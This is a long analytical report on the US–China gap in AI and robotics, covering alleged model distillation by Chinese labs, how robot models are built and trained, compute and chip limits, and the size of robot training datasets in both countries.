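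The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar case on September 8, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry called the allegations smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations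 and smears*). Chinese officials had been a little more open in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American officials that they might act in cases of intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, AsiaOne reports.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese labs used fake accounts and copied competitors' models without permission, which the ministry's defense of the technique does not address.

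### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

American officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap, and each side has an interest in its answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

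The number of exchanges in the campaigns shows how hard the companies tried, but not how much their models improved. CyberScoop reports that the US agencies took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role across Chinese AI.

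Distilled answers could supply only a small part of a model's training text. If each of Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges yielded 5,000 useful tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, they would total about 755 billion tokens, or 2% of Qwen3's training text. But a small amount can still matter a great deal late in training, when a developer takes a model already trained on a wide range of text and improves its ability to solve problems.

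Distillation may explain more of the progress in particular skills. Anthropic says that Z.ai targeted the hacking abilities of leading American models shortly before it released GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 turned out to be good at hacking, but Z.ai also built its own puzzles, so the results don't show how much distillation contributed.

The recent crackdown on distillation is a rough test of whether Chinese labs depend heavily on distilled data, because if they do, their next models should suffer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 fits heavy dependence, and one of The Business Times' sources partly blames it on the safeguards. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, was only about two months behind the frontier.

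Neither case is clear evidence, because the labs could still use answers they had collected earlier. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* also reports that many Chinese developers have turned to Google's models for answers to train on. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers, but outsiders cannot do this because the leading Chinese labs do not publish their full training sets. For the same reason, nobody outside the labs can say how much expert-written material each side has, or how good it is.

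## How much does a robot's AI depend on large models and computing power?

Robot models are still so small that China's shortage of chips hardly affects their training. A start-up in Hangzhou can download the same base model as one in San Francisco and adapt it on a few dozen processors. China's lag in general AI affects robots mainly when a large language model controls the machine directly, which is still slow and expensive. The lag would matter much more if robot models grew to need thousands of processors.

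### How developers build a VLA

Most developers start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A VLM can recognize a cup and interpret "clear the table", but it can't move a robot's arm, so developers add a part, often called an action head, that outputs actions.

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple version. It adds one extra token to the input, and a small network converts the VLM's internal representation of that token into a chunk of movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

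The developer then trains the combined model on demonstrations, which people often record by teleoperation. Training reduces roughly

loss = (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)² + gripper error

where the gripper error is large if the model gives a low probability to the right choice between opening and closing the gripper. Zhang and colleagues adjust the whole model at this stage, because freezing parts of the VLM made performance much worse.

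A model that only copies demonstrations has trouble recovering from mistakes, because a slightly misplaced hand can leave the robot in a position that no demonstration covered. If clearing a table takes 20 chunks and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete the whole task only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Raising the success rate of each chunk to 99.5% would raise that of the whole task to 90%. Developers therefore often let the robot try, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and add the corrections to the training data. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and training strengthens the actions that led to success.

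Unitree followed the first three steps with the VLA it released in January 2026. According to *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, Unitree started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and continued training it on tasks such as locating objects in three dimensions, breaking a job into steps and predicting paths. It then cleaned public robot datasets, kept about 340 hours of recordings, and trained the model to predict actions from them. Unitree also trained it to predict how an action would change a scene and to infer which action had occurred between two scenes. Finally, Unitree added an action head and trained the model on 12 kinds of task recorded on its G1 humanoid.

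### World models as an alternative

A VLA can choose a movement without predicting what will happen next. X Square's *WALL-WM* (2026) distinguishes VLAs from "world-action models", which explicitly link a robot's actions to what it will see afterwards. Developers usually build world-action models on a video generator instead of a VLM.

Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025) describes the company's first model of this kind. Unitree further trained a video-generation model on Open-X, a public collection of robot recordings, to generate plausible video of a robot carrying out an instruction. In decision mode, the resulting world model predicts how the scene will develop, and an action head uses the prediction to choose movements. In simulation mode, it generates video of what should happen when a robot makes a series of planned movements, so that a robot model can be trained without a robot.

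This approach is attractive mainly because ordinary video is plentiful and shows how objects fall, bend and slide. But such video doesn't include motor commands, so developers still need robot data to teach the model which actions to take. Generating video is also slow. Some newer designs use video prediction during training and skip it when the robot is working.

Unitree has since combined the two approaches. 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, a model with six billion parameters that Unitree trained on about 2,500 hours of robot recordings. The model predicts only the regions of the next image that the robot's action will change. When a robot packs a phone into a box, for example, the model can ignore the table because only the arm and the phone move. A final part turns these predictions into continuous movements of the arms, hands and legs.

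The article, which is very favourable to Unitree, reports that this one model covers 64 tasks, including making a bed and taking out rubbish. It gives no success rates, so the number shows the range of Unitree's training more than the model's reliability.

### Where the base models come from

Leading robot models in both countries start from fairly small models that anyone can download. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses an open model with three billion parameters and Figure's Helix uses one with seven billion, according to an essay by ameliakmichael. π0's open model is Google's PaliGemma. Unitree used Qwen2.5-VL for its first vision-language-action (VLA) model and Qwen3-VL for its newer model.

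| Robot model | Developer | Base model | Maker of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Physical Intelligence (US) | PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | Google (US) |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | Unitree (China) | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Alibaba (China) |
| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | Unitree (China) | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Alibaba (China) |

Chinese and American developers also build on each other's models. According to Humanoid.Guide's *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, Unitree's first VLA draws on Nvidia's GR00T as well as on Qwen. Nvidia built Cosmos-Reason1, a model for reasoning about physical scenes, on Qwen2.5-VL. A ban on either country's open models would therefore inconvenience robot developers in both countries.

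Even a gap in the quality of base models might make little difference. Zhang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba's Qwen team, turned 24 VLMs into VLAs by the same method and tested them in three simulators. Starting from a VLM was consistently better than training from scratch, but a VLM's general ability poorly predicted how well the resulting VLA controlled a robot. Kosmos-2, a model from 2023, beat the much newer Qwen2.5-VL in some of the tests. Extra training on skills that seem useful for robots, such as pointing at objects or judging depth, did not reliably help.

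The weak point was the part of the VLM that processes images. VLMs learn from captions and questions about pictures, which rarely require as much precision as controlling a gripper. These results are more credible because Alibaba had nothing to gain from finding that its own models had no clear advantage. But the tests used simulated robots and mostly models with one to ten billion parameters, so they can't show whether a far larger base model would do better.

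The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) similarly concludes that, across the field, a new frontier model doesn't usually lead to a better robot model, because small VLMs already understand commands and recognize objects well enough for use in robots. If that is right, China's lag of a few months in general-purpose models does little harm at this layer.

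Open base models therefore remove most of the gap between the two countries here, but only for companies that use them. Google DeepMind builds its Gemini Robotics models on Gemini, which rivals cannot download. If large base models turn out to matter, Google will have one, and most robotics companies in either country will have to rely on whatever others release.

### What it costs to train a robot model

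The rule from the first section, six operations per parameter per token, gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a developer trains a model with seven billion parameters on one trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations

That is about 2,400 times fewer than 10²⁶, a level that no AI model had reached before Grok 3 in February 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. An H100 running at 20% of its peak 8-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 64 of them would need

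4.2 × 10²² / (64 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.64 million seconds, or about 19 days.

The run would cost about $73,000, assuming a rent of $2.50 per processor per hour. The new US limit on renting chips abroad would still allow a Chinese company to use 760 H100s, enough to finish the run in less than two days.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many real robot models, though only up to June 2025. The last column below is based on Epoch's figures and the same assumption of 64 processors.

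| Model | Developer | Operations | Time on 64 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT-1B | Tsinghua University | 4.1 × 10²² | 19 days |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10²² | 28 days |
| Helix | Figure | 8.8 × 10²² | 40 days |
| GR00T N1.5 | Nvidia | 5.8 × 10²³ | 262 days |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted to robots | Nvidia (base model) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| Grok 4, for comparison | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 619 years |

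The Chinese model RDT-1B and the American π0 came out in the same month and needed similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI found that even the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. It concluded that a lack of compute did not seem to be holding these models back.

These totals appear to include the training of the base model. Epoch AI gives PaLM-SayCan, a robot system from 2022, the same figure as PaLM, the language model inside it. A company that downloads its base model has to do only the remaining training, which can take very little computing. Unitree, for example, used 340 hours of robot recordings for its first VLA. If a developer sampled that many hours ten times a second and each sample took 500 tokens (both assumptions), the recordings would come to about six billion tokens. Training a seven-billion-parameter model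 on them for ten passes would take about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, or nine days on eight processors.

This arithmetic supports the remark by Zhang Jianzhong of Moore Threads, reported by Yicai Global, that a few dozen GPUs are enough for many teams. It also shows how the next generation of models could need the thousands or tens of thousands he forecast.

Generalist, an American start-up, trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours of recordings, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Under the assumptions above, ten passes through that much data would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 64 processors two and a half years, or 1,000 processors two months. Training a model ten times larger in two months would take 10,000 processors. World models add to the demand for computing power, as the Cosmos figure in the table suggests, because they learn from large amounts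 of video.

A cluster of that size would be a serious expense for a robotics company. Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, so 1,000 processors would cost $40 million and 10,000 would cost $400 million. Unitree has budgeted about $290 million for its whole model project, including staff and data. A cluster of several thousand H100s would also be well above the new limit on renting abroad, so China's chip shortage would begin to affect its robot developers directly.

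### Computing on board the robot

A robot usually has to run its trained model on a computer inside its body, because a robot that sends every image to a data center has to wait for the answer and may have to stop if the connection fails. The onboard computer has to be small, survive knocks and heat, and run on a battery.

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a leading computer for humanoids, can draw up to 130 watts. In an hour, the computer alone could use about a third of the charge in a 400-watt-hour battery.

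Memory sets another limit. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes, and the processor has to read all of them each time it makes a prediction. Jetson Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, so one reading takes

14 / 273 = 0.051 seconds

and the robot can make at most about 20 predictions a second. In practice the calculation itself makes it slower. A much larger model would not even fit. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes even if each parameter needed only half a byte, and Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory.

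日照新闻网's *2026具身智能大脑公司的路线分野* (2026), a promotional article about Ace Robotics, reports that Ace's eight-billion-parameter world model responds in 125 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, while Nvidia's 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3 Nano takes 6,486. At those speeds, Ace's model could guide a robot eight times a second, and Nvidia's only once every six and a half seconds. A twofold difference in size can't by itself explain a 52-fold difference in speed, so the two models probably do different amounts of work for each response. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese model is better designed, but it does show a Chinese company tuning its model to run on an American chip.

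Unitree depends on Nvidia too. It sells versions of the G1 with a Jetson Orin computer, the generation before Thor. Export controls have mostly not affected this trade so far, because the controls on AI chips mainly target data centers. Under the rules of October 2023, a chip not meant for data centers falls under these controls only if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. Thor does about 517 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 517 × 8, or about 4,100. A successor twice as fast would exceed the threshold unless the US changed it, and the US could also restrict the current chips at any time.

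China would find it easier to replace these chips than the ones it needs for training. Thor uses the kind of memory found in phones, so the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei would not affect a Chinese equivalent. The chips can also be smaller, which reduces the share lost to defects. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier, 67% of 200-square-millimetre chips would work, compared with 26% of pieces of silicon as large as those in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

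Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's Jetson computers already exist. D-Robotics, a spin-off of the car-chip designer Horizon Robotics, sells computers made for robots. A robot maker that switched would have to adapt software it may have spent years tuning for Nvidia's hardware, and its robots' AI might run more slowly for a while. A ban on Jetson would therefore probably delay production of Chinese humanoids and make it more expensive, but not stop it.

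### When a language model controls the robot

General-purpose language models can now control robots without being turned into VLAs. The model works as a coding agent, writing and running programs to examine camera images, move the robot, check the result and try again. It usually runs in a data center, so the robot's onboard computer doesn't limit the model's size.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, putting a box on a shelf and watering plants. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

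OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. American models took the top three places, so any Chinese model in the test scored below 53.7.

Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks: playing the piano, using an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. All the models did well at walking. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they got only five dishes into the rack. The models were good at working out what to do and could carry it out if the movement was simple, but they mostly couldn't handle soft or awkwardly placed objects.

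A test on other tasks shows the same weakness. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a new set of workplace tasks that includes making milk tea and coffee.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an earlier simulation in which four American language models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialized model at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a language model recognized a pot but gripped it badly, and lifted it properly only after a hint to hold it by the handles.

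Much depends on what the language model has to control. In July 2026 Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A Stanford project used this approach with GPT-6 and a Unitree G1. According to 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, the project gave the model ready-made tools for navigation, grasping and whole-body movement. So a good Chinese robot with a good motion control model can become more useful when an American company improves its language model.

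The best language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot-control benchmarks into an index on which Astra and Fable 5.2 rank first and second, ahead of every specialized robot model. The leading model's odds of beating π0 on a benchmark doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

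Among the 21 models in Playground's results, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is about as good with robots as its coding scores predict, while Astra is 382 points better than predicted. As on CAISI's scale, 400 points means tenfold odds, so Astra would have about nine times the odds (10^(382/400)) against a model that codes equally well but is only as good with robots as its coding scores predict. Kimi therefore probably trails by more in robot control than its general lag of two or three months would suggest.

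This may not be a national difference, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is also close to the trend. Playground suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their newest models specifically to use robots. If so, Moonshot could do the same. For that, it would need robot tasks and simulators more than a better general-purpose model.

Language models remain too slow and expensive for most robot work. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best model fully succeeded only one time in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, including the failures, or around $11.50 per attempt. In another test, Astra needed 10.1 seconds to respond, according to 中财网's *GPT-6.2 Astra能力跃升 具身智能商业化加速* (2026), whereas a VLA responds several times a second. Playground calculates that the cost per completed task would fall to about $12 within a year if the recent pace continued,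 because the model would fail less often, but three months of unusually fast progress are a weak basis for that forecast.

### Which parts of the AI gap could reach robots

If language models become practical for controlling robots, China's lag in general-purpose models would directly affect its robots. So would its shortage of chips for running models, because every working robot would take up data center capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese robot makers would have to use Chinese models, which would be cheaper but probably some months behind the American ones.

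Frontier models can also help train robots without controlling them. They can write simulators, design practice tasks and judge whether an attempt has succeeded, and a small robot model can learn from the results. Brokers' reports summarized by 中财网 cite Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a system from the Chinese company UBTech as evidence that large models can be used this way. The robot keeps its small, fast onboard model, so power and memory limits matter less. The general AI gap will probably first affect ordinary robots through this kind of training, but the effect should be modest as long as Chinese models are good enough for the job.

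The Foundation for American Innovation goes further and argues that future frontier models might pass a threshold beyond which they rapidly improve robot AI, either by controlling robots or by changing how developers train them. A country a few months behind in general-purpose models could then be further behind in robots than present robot models suggest. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies. Playground's results since September are what one would expect near it, but repeated failures with laundry and dishes suggest that the models have not yet reached it.

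Larger robot models would make computing power matter more. Generalist reported that performance changed sharply once its models passed seven billion parameters, according to Activant Capital. This fits Zhang Jianzhong's view that robot AI will improve with scale as language AI did, but Generalist benefits from that view, and one company's result on its own data doesn't establish a general law. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that stronger base models often made no difference, although they tested much less robot data.

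The limits on onboard computers would not protect Chinese developers from such a change. A company could train a very large model in a data center, then distill it into a smaller one that runs on the robot's own computer. The companies with the most processors would have an advantage in training the large model, even if every robot ran a model of the same size. Scaling up would also require far more recordings of robots at work than most developers now have, so a company with 10,000 processors and 340 hours of data would have little use for most of its processors.

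## Who has more and better data for training robots?

American companies have disclosed the largest collections of robot training data, but these are mainly recordings of people. The largest disclosed collection of recordings made by robots under human control appears to be Chinese. It is harder to say whose data is better, because companies keep most of it private and few experiments compare two datasets in the same model.

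### What developers record

Robot developers have to produce most of their training data themselves, because no stock of recorded movement compares with the text available for language models (Potter 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). A training example usually pairs what a robot sensed at one moment with the movement that came next.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while the robot records the task. Sputnik's *Inside Beijing’s Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off* (2026), a reprint from China's state-run Global Times, describes teleoperation at a state-backed center in Beijing. Each robot has its own trainer, who wears a virtual-reality headset and guides it through a task such as putting fruit in a box. Three cameras on the robot's head and hands film the task, and sensors record its joint angles and the forces on its joints.

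Teleoperation recordings match what the robot can do, but each hour of recording occupies a robot and a person. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. Potter understands that only a fraction of the data is useful for training.

With a handheld gripper, a person can record a task without a robot. The tool is shaped like a robot's gripper, carries a camera and tracks its own position. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) found that about 90% of the recordings made with such grippers in many ordinary places were valid, although the tracking can fail near plain surfaces. Generalist uses wearable pincers that it calls "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Such tools are cheap and let people work at a natural speed, but they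 record nothing about a robot's joints or balance.

Video from a camera worn on the head can be cheaper still. Figure pays people to film their chores and jobs through an app called Index. By August 2026 they had uploaded 16 million videos and earned $15 million, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. That is less than a dollar a video on average. Developers have to estimate the movements from the images, which don't show how hard the hands pressed.

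Companies in both countries supply this kind of data or the equipment for it. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, pays gig workers to film physical work, and that its customers include three frontier AI labs. In China, the camera maker Orbbec sells head-mounted recorders, according to *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems* (Li, 2026).

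Simulation lets many copies of a robot practise at once. Skild AI's S1 model played soccer against itself for more than 140 simulated years, or about 1.2 million hours, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Even so, Skild first had to give the model drills based on human movement. Simulation works well for balance and walking, because engineers can model a robot's body quite accurately, but it is less reliable for handling towels and cables. Figure used simulation and over 1,000 hours of human motion data to train the motion control model described in its *Introducing Helix 02*.

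Robots that already do useful work can record training data as they go, including the odd situations and failures that staged demonstrations leave out. But a company can't collect this data until it has built a robot good enough to use, and a robot that does one job all day records little variety.

| Source | What it records | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images, joint positions, sometimes force | A robot and an operator for every hour | Slow, often clumsy movements |
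| Handheld gripper | Images and the gripper's path | The person's time | No data on the robot's joints or balance |
| Wearable camera | What the person saw and did | Small payments, then heavy filtering | No force; movements must be estimated |
| Simulation | Everything in the simulated scene | Computing power and building the scenes | Poor match for soft or awkward objects |
| Robots at work | Real conditions, including failures | Robots reliable enough to employ | Little variety in each job |

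### The largest disclosed datasets

AgiBot World is China's best-known open robot dataset. The full version, released by AgiBot in 2025, contains about one million recordings, or roughly 3,000 hours, of 100 robots attempting tasks under human control. It covers 217 tasks in about 100 scenes, many of which AgiBot built as replicas of homes, shops and workplaces. Because anyone can download it, American developers can use it too.

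Robbyant, the robotics business of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, has disclosed that it trained its model on 160,000 hours of data, according to 凤凰网's *中国具身智能上半年融资935亿元，制造业优势成训练机器人AI大脑天然试验场* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting. Of those hours, 50,000 came from robots that people guided through tasks. Spirit AI employs about 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial movements. If each produced five usable hours a day (an assumption), the company would gain 5,000 hours a day, or more than a million in a working year. The Reuters reporting contains no total for X Square.

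The Shijingshan center had built more than 600 training scenarios and conducted about 15,000 exercises in basic skills by July 2026, Sputnik reports. This total isn't directly comparable with AgiBot World's, because an exercise may contain many attempts. If each exercise were a single attempt, Shijingshan's total would be 1.5% of AgiBot World's.

The American company Generalist had 270,000 hours of training data in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week, according to *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, roughly in line with that pace. Generalist trained its base models on recordings from devices that people wore, without any robot data, so these are not hours of robots working.

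Figure collects far more raw material. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that by September the users of Index were uploading about 35 minutes of video every second. That is about 50,400 hours a day, enough to match Generalist's whole collection as of November 2025 in just over five days. Figure then removes poor, fraudulent and repetitive videos, but does not say what share it keeps. If it kept only a tenth, it would still gain about 35,000 hours a week.

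Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024 and has probably collected much more since. Tesla does not appear to have published how much data it has collected for its Optimus humanoid. It reportedly moved in 2025 from motion-capture suits and teleoperation towards filming workers with wearable cameras.

| Developer | Country | Date | Disclosed size | Main kind |
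|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | US | April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | People with wearable devices |
| Figure | US | September 2026 | 50,400 hours uploaded a day, before filtering | Video of people |
| Physical Intelligence | US | 2024 | About 10,000 hours | Teleoperation |
| Robbyant | China | November 2026 | 160,000 hours | 50,000 hours of guided robots; the rest unspecified |
| AgiBot World | China | 2025 | About 1 million attempts, 3,000 hours | Teleoperation |
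| Shijingshan | China | July 2026 | About 15,000 exercises | Mainly teleoperation |

The fairest comparison is between Robbyant's 50,000 hours, π0's 10,000 and AgiBot World's 3,000, since all three datasets come largely from robots under human control. Robbyant's figure is much the largest, but it is also the most recent. Generalist's total is about three times Robbyant's, though the two collections may contain quite different kinds of data. Figure reports a rate of uploading and Skild reports simulated years, so neither number is directly comparable with the others.

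Both countries are far from having as much data as some in the industry think they need. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot, who also runs the data company Maniformer, estimates that robots need 100 million hours of data to reach a success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks, Gasgoo reports. Generalist would need about 190 years to collect that at its November 2025 pace. Index would need five and a half years at its September pace if every uploaded hour counted. Yao put the data available for robots at less than a ten-thousandth of the text available for language models, which he equated with 10 billion hours of speech. That implies less than a million hours of robot data, which Index's raw uploads alone would exceed in about three weeks at its September pace.

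### What more data does for a robot

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, ran one of the most careful experiments on this question. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and tested the models trained on them more than 15,000 times on real robots. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, pour water into a mug and set the bottle on a coaster. In another, it had to place a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing the right way.

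To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, the researchers changed the number of objects, places and demonstrations independently. They tested each model only on objects or in places it had not seen, and gave points for each step. Models trained with eight objects earned over 80% of the possible points on new objects, and those trained with 32 earned over 90%. New places were harder than new objects. Doubling the demonstrations in each place from about 50 to about 100 made almost no difference, but adding places kept improving the scores.

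Based on this, Lin and colleagues proposed collecting 50 demonstrations with one object in each of 32 places, or 1,600 in total. They tested the method on folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places. But each model learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show how much data a robot would need to do everything around a house.

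Physical Intelligence found something similar in 2025 with its π0.5 model. After training on data from about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home.

Generalist studied volume on a much larger scale. It trained models on different shares of its data, adapted each of them to the same 16 sets of tasks, and found that the error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

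error = (c / D)ᵅ

where D is the amount of data and c and α are constants that depend on the task. Suppose α is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. Doubling the data would then cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Generalist's 500,000 hours would give an error about 20% lower than Robbyant's 160,000 if the two kinds of data were equally useful. A lead of this size would therefore help, but less than the raw totals suggest.

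Generalist also concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume, but its published results give little support for this. Models trained on eight mixtures of data from different suppliers had prediction errors that differed by less than 5%, and Generalist didn't compare this difference with the effect of adding more data. More data also helped only if the model was large enough, as models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving.

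Generalist's GEN-0 model succeeded 64% of the time on average at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, and its successor, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time. A model without pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) succeeded 19% of the time. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. Data explains only part of GEN-1's improvement over GEN-0, because Generalist also gave it more computing power and better algorithms.

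Figure's test of Helix 2.5 isolates the effect of pretraining better. In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot passed only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

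Two models had the same design and the same data on the three test tasks, but only one had first trained on Figure's Index dataset. That model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), compared with 9% for the other, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Chance could account for only a few percentage points of the difference. No test task made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, which makes it less likely that Figure got this result by filling the dataset with examples of the test tasks.

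The experiment has limits. Figure calls the result "zero-shot" because the robot had not practiced in the homes or with the objects, but it had trained on all three tasks elsewhere. The weaker model also started from random parameters. Most developers start from a vision-language model, and a baseline that did so would probably have scored higher than 9%. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did start from a vision-language model, and it needed twice as much task data, some of it from the test site, to match the new model at a single site.

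极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that Figure's model generalizes. Three household tasks are a small sample, and a robot that fails 44% of the time is far from replacing a cleaner. But if the method holds up, it matters for the comparison with China, because Helix 2.5 learned from people's movements and did not need a language company's base model.

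### Can one robot learn from another's data?

Robots have different arms, hands and cameras, so a movement that works on one may fail on another. How useful a country's total data is therefore depends on how well data from one robot can train another.

The best-known early test was fairly encouraging. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a group of universities pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. They then tested Google's robot on skills that appeared only in another robot arm's recordings. It succeeded about 76% of the time after training on the pooled data, compared with 27% without it. When the researchers left out the other arm's recordings, the rate fell to 43%, so the robot had learned something from them.

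AgiBot later found that models pretrained on AgiBot World performed 30% better on average than those pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a Chinese dataset and a largely Western one. The result is evidence of AgiBot World's quality, but AgiBot helped run the test. AgiBot World's recordings also come from one kind of robot under consistent conditions, while Open X-Embodiment combines data from separate university projects.

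Pooling data from different robots can also fail. Liu Dong, who runs the Chinese company XYZ Embodied AI, told a conference in July 2026 that his company had tried training on more than 200,000 data points from over 20 brands of robot, but the mixture was unusable. The company had to build its own system to convert every camera view and joint reading to one format before training worked, Gasgoo reports. Even two robots of the same model can differ, because manufacturing tolerances vary between batches.

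Training on a variety of robot bodies seems to help with walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues generated about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs, and trained one model to control them all. The model then controlled real robots it had not trained on, including some with altered joint limits. Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects, though, so this result may not apply to hands.

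The biggest difference to bridge is between a human body and a robot's. Physical Intelligence treated people as another type of robot, using the 3D positions of their hands as the actions and no special method to bridge the difference. Human video helped much more when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robot data, and it nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes how the company's robots learned to navigate from human video alone.

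This research could reduce the value of the kind of data China has most of. If video of people is a good substitute for teleoperation, a company no longer needs halls full of robots, and differences between robot bodies matter mainly in the last hour or so of training. But Physical Intelligence's result suggests that varied robot data makes video of people more useful, so Chinese companies might get more out of such video than a newcomer would.

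### The case for a Chinese advantage

China has many factories, relatively cheap labor and a government that wants to fund robot training. 凤凰网 argues that others will find this combination hard to copy, because Chinese developers can work directly with robot makers and industrial customers and improve their models on real production lines. At the battery maker CATL, Spirit AI's robots already plug in flexible cables for battery tests, and CATL reports a success rate above 99%.

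The Chinese state shares the cost of collecting robot training data. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for training facilities for embodied AI. Before such centers existed, each company had to buy robots and build its own training rooms. The Shijingshan center now sells data to model developers and trains robots for particular workstations. The first three of its five planned phases collect data from desktop robots, full-size humanoids and touch sensors, and the last two will support training foundation models.

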